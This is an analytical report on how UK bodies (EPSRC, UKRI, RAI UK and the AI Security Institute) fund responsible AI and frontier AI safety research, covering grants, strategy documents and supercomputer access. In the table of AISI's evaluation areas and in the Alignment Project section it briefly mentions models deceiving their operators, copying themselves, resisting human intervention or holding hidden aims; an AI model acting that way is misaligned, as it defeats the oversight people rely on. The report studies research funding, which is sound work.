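# EPSRC's responsible AI funding and UK frontier AI safety policy

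## The bodies involved and what their official documents say

The United Kingdom funds research on making artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthy through two public channels. The first is the research councils, which award grants to universities and whose officials call the subject "responsible and trustworthy AI". The second is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside central government whose staff test the most capable AI models and study the most serious harms they might cause. Both channels took their present form in 2023, and both answered to the same ministry until July 2026. Ministers and funders use official documents to set out what each body is for and whom it should work with, so these documents are the obvious place to check whether the two channels operate as a single programme, or whether the people who designed one at least had the other in mind.

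### Who pays and who decides

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds university research in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. It belongs to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, which contains six other research councils, the business-funding agency Innovate UK, and Research England. EPSRC leads on AI within UKRI, and its executive chair, Charlotte Deane, is also responsible for UKRI's AI programme as a whole.

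UKRI gets its money from a sponsoring ministry, which from 2023 to July 2026 was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its corporate plan, UKRI (2025) gave DSIT's contribution for the financial year 2025-26 as £8.8 billion. DSIT also had a say over UKRI's direction. In its annual report, UKRI (2026) described its new objectives as agreed with DSIT. Under a long-standing convention called the Haldane principle, ministers set budgets and broad priorities, while expert reviewers choose among the proposals that researchers submit.

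The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, so ministers decide its remit. It awards some grants but also has a large research staff of its own. On its website, AISI reports a budget of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and over £15 million in grant funding.

The government broke up DSIT in July 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out where its work went. AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, though AISI's website still lists DSIT as its parent department. Science and innovation, UKRI's field, went to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The two channels therefore shared a parent department for about three years but no longer do. The Cabinet Office and DBIST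 are still linked through the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whose October 2026 speech they published jointly.

### Terms and dates

Responsible AI is research on making AI fair, accountable, explainable and reliable where people use it. A typical project might check whether software that helps doctors spot breast cancer misses more tumours in some groups of women than in others. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm. The usual example is a model that gives a small group the knowledge to make a biological weapon.

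These terms do not divide the field neatly. A researcher can study racial bias in a frontier model, and a system that designs toxic molecules could do enormous damage without being general-purpose.

UKRI's call for a national responsible AI consortium closed to applicants in January 2023. In April the Prime Minister and the technology secretary announced the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June UKRI gave £31 million to the winning consortium, Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), which the University of Southampton leads. In November the government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent institute, AISI.

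Applicants had finished their proposals about three months before ministers announced any frontier safety body, and some nine months before the government published what the permanent institute would do. The research-council programme could not have been a response to frontier safety policy, because there was no such policy when UKRI designed it. This timing explains much of the distance between the two channels without assuming that either side was avoiding the other. It does not explain the distance in documents from November 2023 onwards, when both bodies existed and officials could easily have included each in the other's plans.

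### The founding paper

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which DSIT presented to Parliament in the month of the summit, is the closest thing AISI has to a charter. It sets the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and gives it three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for decisions to release one.

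DSIT defined AI safety very broadly, as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world, and could be physical, psychological, social or economic. By that definition, almost all responsible AI research is AI safety research. For example, research on how to stop a bank's model from wrongly turning down loan applicants from one ethnic group would count, because the model does economic harm to individuals.

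The institute's scope was narrower than the definition. DSIT told it to concentrate on the most advanced systems, which DSIT called "advanced" or "frontier" AI, though it acknowledged that people dispute both terms. DSIT also included narrow systems with a high potential for harm. It expected the first evaluations to cover four areas, and for most of them it indicated whose expertise the institute would use.

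| Area | What the institute would test | Whose work it would draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Whether a model helps people commit cybercrime, misuse biology or chemistry, spread disinformation or acquire weapons | Experts inside and outside government, without names |
| Societal impacts | Psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and trust, systemic discrimination | The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Turing Institute, BRAID and RAI UK |
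| System safety and security | Whether safeguards hold against determined attackers | Specialists in safety-critical infrastructure and in auditing |
| Loss of control | Whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene | Nobody specified |

BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) is the responsible AI programme of the Arts and Humanities Research Council, another part of UKRI. BRAID and RAI UK each appear once in the paper, both in the societal-impacts row. DSIT evidently saw the research-council programmes as a source of knowledge about bias, privacy and democracy, and did not link them to weapons, broken safeguards or models that escape human control.

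That may have been a fair judgement of what the programmes could offer at the time, since RAI UK was about five months old. But the subject matter did not require it. Responsible AI research also covers auditing and assurance, which DSIT wanted for its safeguards work. DSIT's list of possible research projects for the institute even included ways to check training data for bias and to reduce the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants. The list does not mention the university programmes already funded to work on such topics, and the paper does not name UKRI or EPSRC.

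The sentence about RAI UK and BRAID is good evidence of what officials intended in November 2023, but it is no evidence that anybody followed it up. DSIT attached no money, staff, date or joint committee to the idea of building on the two programmes, so the sentence contains no specific commitment that a later reader could check. AISI may have been in weekly contact with Southampton, or may never have contacted it. Only evidence of later activity, such as grants, shared facilities and joint papers, can show which happened.

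DSIT had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce. It promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024-25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary in the new Labour government, told Parliament that he was replacing "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, which was then fifteen months old. His statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), said the institute would work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. The partners he listed were the defence ministry's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the National Cyber Security Centre and the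 wider national security community. He did not mention any research council or responsible AI programme.

Loss of control remained in scope. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, on the possibility that danger comes from the models themselves and not only from people misusing them.

Part of the societal-impacts area was no longer central to the institute's work. Kyle told Parliament that this work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". His department would deal with those matters through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition, and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems do what their suppliers promise.

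Kyle presented all this as a better label for the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the same ministry's 2023 paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate. Perhaps the team had never done much about bias, despite the ministry's plans, in which case Kyle was describing its practice accurately. Even so, the official account of AISI's job had changed in the one area where DSIT had linked the institute to RAI UK and BRAID.

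Some work in that area remains after the change. "Does not centre on" is weaker than "will not study", and AISI's current list of research topics still includes human influence (how AI could shift people's views and reduce their autonomy) and societal resilience (how society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI). Both topics have clear precursors in the 2023 items on manipulation and democracy. Bias, privacy and discrimination, which are much more central to responsible AI research, are not on the list. Officials therefore acknowledge less common ground than they did at the start, and what remains mostly concerns persuasion and institutions.

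Kyle's assurance that his department, DSIT, would look after fairness elsewhere depended on the department continuing to exist. When the Cabinet Office announced DSIT's break-up, it did not specify who would take over the fairness and assurance work.

### UKRI's plan for 2026 to 2030

UKRI's *AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework*, published in February 2026, is the research councils' central document on AI. According to the government's press release, reproduced by the political archive UKPOL, UKRI will spend a record £1.6 billion directly on AI over the four years from 2026 to 2030, making it UKRI's biggest single investment area. That is roughly £400 million a year, about six times AISI's annual budget, but part of the money is for work that UKRI does on DSIT's behalf, and most of it has little to do with safety, however safety is defined.

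UKRI divided the framework into six priorities:

- developing AI technology and its foundations
- using AI to transform research
- skills and talent
- innovation and adoption
- responsible and trustworthy AI
- data and infrastructure

It published no split of the money between them in the framework, so the share for responsible AI is unknown.

UKRI set itself three goals for responsible AI by 2031. It wants regulated sectors to be running AI systems that researchers have validated and that are demonstrably safe, fair and accountable. It wants policy, regulation and public trust to have adapted to AI, with help from UKRI-funded evidence. It also wants the UK to be among the leaders on global standards for "safer, greener AI". UKRI plans to bring researchers, regulators and users of AI together in single funding programmes, and to fund both technical research on assurance, safety, explainability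 and bias and social research on how organisations deploy AI.

These are aims for AI in use, in places like hospitals and banks. A project on frontier models could qualify under the heading of "safety", though UKRI's wording doesn't specifically invite one. Alignment, the research field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, comes up only in Deane's foreword. She lists it first among the issues that UKRI must "understand and take account of", ahead of environmental impact, malicious use and appropriate regulation, but none of the six priorities mentions it. The plan does not mention catastrophic risk. It uses the word "frontier" in its aim of attracting frontier labs to the UK, which treats the companies whose models AISI tests as prospective investors.

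UKRI's 2026 strategy doesn't mention AISI either. An omission from a short strategy is usually weak evidence, because such a document has to leave most things out. It is somewhat stronger evidence here, because UKRI named other partners, including the British Business Bank, the UK Metascience Unit and DSIT, and undertook to work with unnamed national security agencies on AI for infrastructure protection, intelligence and cyber defence. AISI was by then a well-known part of DSIT, UKRI's sponsoring ministry. But the omission cannot mean that AISI and the research councils had no dealings, because they had already run grant schemes together. The official documents therefore seem to be an unreliable guide to the links between these bodies, since DSIT announced a link in 2023 without providing for it and UKRI left existing links out of its 2026 strategy.

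UKRI ended the framework by promising to publish a delivery plan "shortly". No separate plan for AI seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but in July UKRI published its delivery plan for 2026 to 2027, which covers its whole £9.2 billion budget and has a passage on the AI strategy. The passage makes some specific commitments. At least 90% of the postgraduate students UKRI funds should have access to AI training, and UKRI will open at least four new supercomputing services. The passage also mentions new Fundamental AI Research Labs for novel work.

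The responsible AI commitment is less substantial. UKRI will offer new training for small and medium-sized firms through BRAID, and it repeats the aim of joint leadership on standards. The AI passage does not mention AISI, catastrophic risk or RAI UK, the larger and more technical of the two programmes DSIT had named in 2023. A one-year plan for an entire funding agency has to be selective, and UKRI describes its contents as examples, so RAI UK's absence does not mean that its funding has stopped. However, the delivery plan does not connect the fifth priority to the government's work on frontier models.

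### New money and the question of a law

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package that included an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards. The Treasury did not say over what period AISI will spend the money. The sum is nearly twice AISI's current annual budget and almost four times the whole RAI UK award. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) linked the announcement to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had increased the pressure on governments to act.

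The other items under the Treasury's security heading were these:

- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", including a £25 million challenge fund for British firms

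With AISI's share, these total £415 million. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the combined total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. The Treasury named no research council in the security items, and their subjects (pathogens, hacking, model testing) are much closer to the list Kyle gave in 2025 than to the one DSIT drew up in 2023. They do not include fairness or accountability.

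Standards could be the exception. The Treasury wants AISI to develop them, and Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute would play a significant part in shaping technical standards. UKRI wants the UK to help lead the world on standards for safer AI by 2031. The two bodies' work therefore overlaps, and neither the Treasury nor UKRI has explained how they will divide it. Standards are a more promising area for the two bodies to work together than bias was, because a standard for testing a frontier model needs the kind of measurement and assurance research that UKRI wants to fund.

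How much those standards will matter depends partly on whether Parliament gives them legal force, and the government has sent mixed signals about this. In early October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A few days later, Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Around the same time, ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

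In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including no statutory power to obtain access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee was a slightly odd one to write the report, because it scrutinises DBIST, the ministry on the research councils' side of the July split, while AISI sits in the Cabinet Office. But the old science committee had lost its department, and Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) described how its official remit was to shrink to the Government Office for Science.

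The government has so far chosen to wait for other countries before legislating on AI. At the start of December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common safeguards through the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, before introducing a dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further in a BBC interview on 6 December, rejecting calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the Prime Minister and from MI6,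 the foreign intelligence service.

Reynolds's position and the October clause do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can want the power to inspect a company without wanting to make every company submit to tests. For now, AISI's access to unreleased models depends on the leading companies' pledge to allow it, which DSIT described in 2023.

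## Where the grant money went

Award records are a stricter test than strategy documents of how closely the two channels work together. Officials can promise cooperation in a strategy without spending anything, but a grant needs a budget and somebody to choose the winners.

Three programmes matter most. RAI UK is the research councils' own responsible AI programme. The Systemic AI Safety Grants, which AISI ran with EPSRC and Innovate UK, fund ways to protect the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. The Alignment Project, which AISI leads with many backers, funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

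| Programme | Money | Who chose the projects | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAI UK, from 2023 | £31 million, later £35 million | UKRI chose the consortium, which then chose projects | AI in use, for example in hospitals and courts |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, from 2024 | £4 million of a promised £8.5 million | AISI, after EPSRC and Innovate UK had run the review | Risks to society from the spread of frontier AI |
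| Alignment Project, from 2025 | £27 million | AISI, with expert reviewers and a moderation board | Making AI systems do what people intend |

### Responsible AI UK

EPSRC worked with Innovate UK and the research councils for the arts and humanities and for the social sciences to run the call that produced RAI UK. According to the University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), a summary for applicants, the funders had a budget of £31.2 million and planned one award of up to £25 million "at 80% full economic cost". Full economic cost is a project's total cost to the university, including buildings and administration. UKRI normally pays 80%, and the university has to find the rest.

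The headline £31 million could be the cost of the whole project, with UKRI's own share nearer £25 million, since £25 million is about 80% of £31 million. This is only a possibility, because UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* doesn't distinguish between the two when announcing the award, and RAI UK now describes itself as a £35 million UKRI investment. The money comes through EPSRC and the Technology Missions Fund, a UKRI fund for AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology.

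RAI UK passes much of its award on to other researchers. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes its largest grants, which went to three "keystone" projects in 2024 at about £3.5 million each. Marion Oswald at Northumbria University leads the one on law enforcement. She worries about AI tools that take in information from one part of the justice system and affect people's lives in another, where nobody may know how uncertain the output was. For example, a police officer might treat a face-recognition match as a lead, but a jury might later take it as proof.

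Maria Liakata at Queen Mary University of London leads the second project, on the limits of large language models in medicine and law. She pointed out that UK judges may already use such models to summarise cases. Simone Stumpf's team at the University of Glasgow is building software that lets people with no background in AI audit AI systems for bias and for "hallucinations", false information that a model presents as fact. UKRI also gave £750,000 to a project on bringing public voices into AI policy and £650,000 to one on incentives for firms to adopt responsible AI.

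None of these projects is about weapons or loss of control. But Liakata and Stumpf both work on generative AI, the family of models that AISI tests, so they differ from AISI mainly in the harms they look for.

UKRI also wrote in 2024 that RAI UK was developing research "to support ongoing work across major initiatives", and named AISI first among them. It did not say what the support would consist of, and there is little sign of a result. Responsible AI UK's *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants* (2026) announced 11 small projects, averaging about £18,000 each, with partners such as NHS trusts and the mapping agency Ordnance Survey. One team, at the University of Warwick, is working on national AI governance with Singapore's AI safety institute rather than AISI. A round of small grants is weak evidence, though, and RAI UK's researchers may have helped AISI in ways that neither body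 has publicised.

By that time RAI UK had put more than £17 million into projects, about half its total. It had delivered £13 million by the keystone announcement, so most of the project money seems to have gone out in the first year or so. RAI UK did not say how it divides the other half between training, running costs and future grants.

The programme is also nearing its end. UKRI described it in 2024 as lasting four years, which would mean it ends in 2027, but the original call allowed spending until March 2028. RAI UK did not mention a successor in January 2026.

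### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The clearest joint scheme began with AISI. In May 2024 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million for what AISI calls systemic AI safety, which means protecting society from AI's effects without necessarily changing the models. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives the example of a project that might stop fake images spreading on the platforms where people share them, without changing the model that generated them.

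Shahar Avin, a researcher from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was the programme's first head and worked with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at AISI. Avin specialised in catastrophic risk, but the scheme he helped to set up covered subjects much closer to responsible AI. By the October launch, the government was using UKRI's phrase "responsible and trustworthy AI" to explain it.

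The selection had several steps, and the two channels shared them out:

1. More than 300 applicants asked for up to £200,000 each.
2. EPSRC and Innovate UK organised more than 150 outside reviewers, who cut the field to 82.
3. An expert panel assessed those 82. Siân John, an EPSRC member and the chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, chaired it.
4. AISI picked the final 20, about one applicant in 15.

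The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, warned that the funders might shortlist proposals partly by chance. Funders sometimes do this when reviewers cannot separate proposals of similar quality. According to the guide, EPSRC and Innovate UK would administer the peer review and the awards, but AISI would make the final decision. Programme officers from EPSRC and AISI would then keep in regular contact with the winners.

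EPSRC cooperated with AISI by letting it use EPSRC's system for judging proposals, and the cooperation continued after the awards. Nothing in the guide suggests that EPSRC chose the subject or changed its own research priorities as a result.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the winning titles, which are sorted into three groups here. Titles that refer to AI deceiving, evading or overriding the people in charge of it count as loss of control. Titles of projects to study or build AI that makes choices or acts by itself count as agent behaviour. All others count as harm from AI in use. AISI did not publish such a breakdown, so the figures below are an independent count based only on the titles.

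| Group | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harms from AI in use | 14 | Oversight of language models in clinics; AI in high-hazard industries; privacy risks of smart wearables |
| Behaviour of AI agents | 6 | Safety of agents that operate a computer; cooperation among agents in telecoms |
| Loss of control | 0 | None |

Three titles are hard to classify. "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model" counts as agent behaviour because it concerns how AI systems choose. "Towards Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity" also counts as agent behaviour, although it may be a tool to help people judge what they read. "The use of Agentic AI in Judicial Decision-Making" counts as AI in use because its subject is the courts. Other readers could count four to seven agent projects, but they would find little on loss of control. The hard-choices project comes closest, because AISI hopes the project's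 work on decision theory will lead to "safer and more aligned choices".

The zero means little because AISI had aimed the competition away from the safety of the models themselves, but the 14 is more informative. Newton's Tree, a health technology company, won a grant to oversee language models in clinics, and a team at Ulster University won one for AI in judicial decisions. Liakata's RAI UK project also covers medicine and law. AISI mostly funded work that RAI UK could have funded.

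At least one grantee has a direct link to RAI UK. Caitlin Bentley of King's College London, who leads one of the 20 projects, also leads RAI UK's skills programme, according to King's College London's *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023). Another grantee, Michael Bronstein of Oxford, won a UKRI fellowship in the same package of awards that created RAI UK. Seventeen of the 20 projects include a university. This suggests that AISI and the research councils draw on the same pool of researchers, at least for this kind of work, but it doesn't show that the funders coordinate, because researchers can apply to each separately.

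The rest of the money is harder to trace. Ministers said in the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* that the first phase was worth £4 million and that the remainder of the £8.5 million would follow in later phases. AISI had made finding "promising directions for larger grants in Phase 2" one of its tests of success for the first phase. No second phase seems to have opened by December 2026, so about £4.5 million has no visible recipient. AISI may have spent it on other schemes. Between the launch and the announcement of the winners, ministers also renamed the institute and narrowed its official purpose, which could have made a second round on workplaces and courts less attractive.

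AISI expected the winning projects to produce "crucial insights" within 12 months, so most should have finished. But the list of winners only shows what the projects planned to do, so readers can't learn from it what the researchers found or whether a hospital or regulator did anything differently as a result.

### The Alignment Project

AISI then funded research on loss of control through a larger and more international fund. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million. New backers had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and its staff helped those applicants improve their plans, and 60 won funding.

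The three projects that AISI described in detail are very different from RAI UK's. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden aims. Economists at Yale and MIT are using the theory of rules and incentives to study how to control advanced AI, including what an AI should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer a model towards safe behaviour.

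UKRI has backed the project from the start. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, EPSRC's Charlotte Deane said that her council was coordinating its efforts with AISI and "strengthening the coherence of our national AI ecosystem". This is the most direct statement by anyone at EPSRC of a connection with AISI, and it concerns alignment. UKRI barely mentioned alignment in its AI strategy, although it published the strategy in the same month that AISI listed UKRI among the project's supporters.

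UKRI is one of 16 funders listed on the project's website, but the size of its contribution does not seem to be public. The only public amounts are £5.6 million from OpenAI and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. UKRI may have paid several million pounds or very little, and some of its support could have been in kind. Its listing is good evidence that the research councils regard alignment as a proper use of their support, but it is little guide to how much they want to spend on it.

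EPSRC does not appear to have run the selection this time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each shortlisted applicant a sponsor from its own research staff and worked on a faster timetable than universities are used to. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AISI, 2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funded directly and six to 24 months for the rest. RAI UK, by comparison, got at least four years. One applicant objected that projects had to begin within two weeks of the funding decision, leaving no time to recruit researchers.

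The future of the fund is uncertain. In February 2026 AISI said that applications for a second round would open that summer. A later notice on AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason for the change. One possible explanation is that the first round used up the fund, so a second would have needed new money. In February the total "available" was £27 million, and the later notice says that over £27 million went out in the first round. The Treasury's extra £120 million for AISI is for testing and standards.

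### EPSRC money outside the three programmes

Lists of awards from named programmes leave out a great deal, because EPSRC also funds researchers who propose their own projects. A mathematician funded this way to study why neural networks fail may never use the word "safety". Some of this funding goes to security. The University of Warwick's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts* describes a £1 million EPSRC grant for AI tools to help intelligence analysts make faster and more confident assessments.

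The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, was first on that project's list of recipients and gets far larger sums in core funding. In 2024 a panel reviewing the institute for EPSRC recommended five more years of support, and the government announced £100 million for work on health, the environment and defence. The institute was also a partner in the Systemic AI Safety Grants when Donelan announced them, and three of its researchers later won one of the 20 grants, for work on disinformation during security incidents. According to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, it had also been doing more on responsible AI and ethics.

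In July 2025 Peter Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, acknowledging its independence but demanding that it put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first, under leaders with a suitable background. Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, reported that the institute should keep the funding it needed for its existing strategy, but that ministers might review its longer-term funding the following year. Kyle also promised to maintain its separate research income from defence and national security for three years.

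It is debatable how much research the letter ended. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* linked it to the loss of 78 projects. But the institute's chief scientist had said in April, three months before the letter, that only 22 of 104 projects would continue. Kyle therefore did not start the cuts, though he may have decided which subjects survived.

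In November 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that health and the environment were still two of the institute's three main challenges (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). But according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, the institute's leaders allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. Those are the Turing's closest subjects to responsible AI, and its director of public policy had welcomed the systemic grants on its behalf.

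EPSRC's funding for The Alan Turing Institute appears to have continued, with stricter conditions. In April 2026 UKRI published the findings of a further review in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The review panel called for a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". It also judged the institute's value for money unsatisfactory and wanted the institute to agree a framework with EPSRC for measuring it. UKRI did not announce a cut, and gave the institute until September to produce a plan.

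Ministers have moved a large EPSRC investment away from responsible AI without clearly moving it closer to AISI's work on frontier safety. Software that helps an intelligence analyst, for example, uses AI for security but doesn't show whether a frontier model would deceive its operators.

The institute's position has improved since the spring. At the end of November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress", so an early withdrawal of EPSRC's support looks less likely.

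## Who gets to use the public AI supercomputers

A researcher who wants to know why an AI model behaves as it does usually has to train one, or retrain an existing one, and compare the versions. With large models, that takes far more specialised chips than most universities own. DSIT wrote in AISI's founding paper that safety research would "also depend on access to compute", meaning computing power, a passage Alam (2024) reproduced in slides about the Bristol supercomputer. Whoever allocates time on the UK's public AI supercomputers therefore has some influence over which safety research happens, regardless of which projects receive grants.

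### How safety became part of the case

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's set of public supercomputers for AI. The government announced £100 million for it in the March 2023 Budget, on the advice of an independent review of the country's computing needs. On 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ministers tripled the sum to £300 million. They allotted £225 million of this to Isambard-AI, a machine at the University of Bristol, and planned to link it to Dawn, a smaller one at Cambridge.

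According to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, the Frontier AI Taskforce would have priority access to the supercomputers, and it and leading researchers would use them to analyse the safety of advanced models. Ministers also promised breakthroughs in drug discovery and clean energy, and wanted Dawn to be used for fusion, healthcare and climate modelling.

Safety can't have been the original reason for the AIRR, because ministers included it in the March Budget, a month before they announced the taskforce. Safety concerns may have helped secure the other £200 million, which ministers announced at a safety summit, but they did not say how much of the machines' time would go to safety work.

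By mid-2026 the official emphasis had changed. Emma Hindley, the DSIT official in charge of the AIRR, was asked why the government had made Isambard-AI such a priority on *Node to Node*, a Bristol Centre for Supercomputing podcast marking the machine's first year. She gave two reasons, faster science and economic growth, and later discussed safety research as one use among many.

### EPSRC's small part

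DSIT funds the AIRR through UKRI. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which runs large scientific facilities, is the lead research council. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* named Tom Griffin, STFC's director of scientific computing, as UKRI's lead for the project. None of this money is EPSRC responsible AI funding, and it does not belong in a total of UK spending on responsible AI.

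UKRI also runs the application system. EPSRC's own role in access is unclear. UKRI published its *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, a call for early users made on DSIT's behalf, at a web address containing EPSRC's name. EPSRC staff may have handled the responses, but this is a guess based on the address, and there is no sign that they set the priorities or chose the successful applicants.

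Researchers with EPSRC grants can use Isambard-AI, but their funding and computing time come from different sources. For example, *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026), a machine-learning paper, lists an EPSRC grant and, separately, the use of Isambard-AI in its acknowledgements.

### A large machine that is already full

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips. Neither number had changed by April 2026, according to Narayan's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Isambard-AI launched in July 2025, and the full system took its first regular users in August, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The University of Cambridge's *Dawn* now lists a second Cambridge machine, Zenith, as part of the AIRR.

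The government plans to increase the AIRR's capacity from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. "AI" here means that the calculations are rough ones using short, 8-bit numbers, which are good enough for much AI work. On the 64-bit calculations that traditional simulations need, Isambard-AI manages about 0.2 exaFLOPS, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* (2025). Ministers used that smaller figure in 2023, so the two announcements can give the false impression that the machine became a hundred times faster.

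Demand has grown quickly too. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, said on the podcast that Isambard-AI had up to 4,000 users on about 1,000 projects. It was always full, and every call for projects drew requests for far more hours than were available, which makes a guaranteed share very valuable.

### Who allocates the time

The rules come from the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published in the month Isambard-AI launched. Ministers wanted "big bets over small wins" and said that they would not spread capacity thinly. They divided access like this:

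| Track | Intended users | Who allocates the time |
|---|---|---|
| General use | Universities, public bodies and firms with shorter projects | UKRI runs the applications |
| Mission-driven science | Larger projects in fields the government has chosen | Expert panels assess bids to themed calls |
| AISI | AISI's own work, including model evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and analysis of frontier risks | AISI |
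| Sovereign AI Unit | Companies and projects backed by the unit, which invests in British AI | The unit |

In 2023, AISI's predecessor had priority access to the supercomputers. AISI now has its own capacity on them and can decide who else may use it. Ministers justified this by saying that AISI needs to work independently and at scale.

There is no such track for RAI UK, BRAID or responsible AI as a subject. A team studying bias in hiring software has to apply through the open calls, alongside teams designing batteries and drugs.

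### What the open calls ask for

The calls measure time in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The main routes since late 2025 have been these:

| Route | GPU hours | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 over three months | Open |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 over three months | Open, for products not yet on the market |
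| Innovator, closed January 2026 | 50,000 to 150,000 over six months | New algorithms, software and AI-assisted research |
| AI for Science, closed December 2025 | 200,000 and 1,000,000 | Materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven discovery |
| AI Open Access, closed July 2026 | 50,000 to 1,400,000 over six or 12 months | The same as AI for Science |

None of the access routes described in the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* has safety or responsible AI as a priority. Neither does the Sovereign AI Unit's call for academics, described in the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, which covered fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security.

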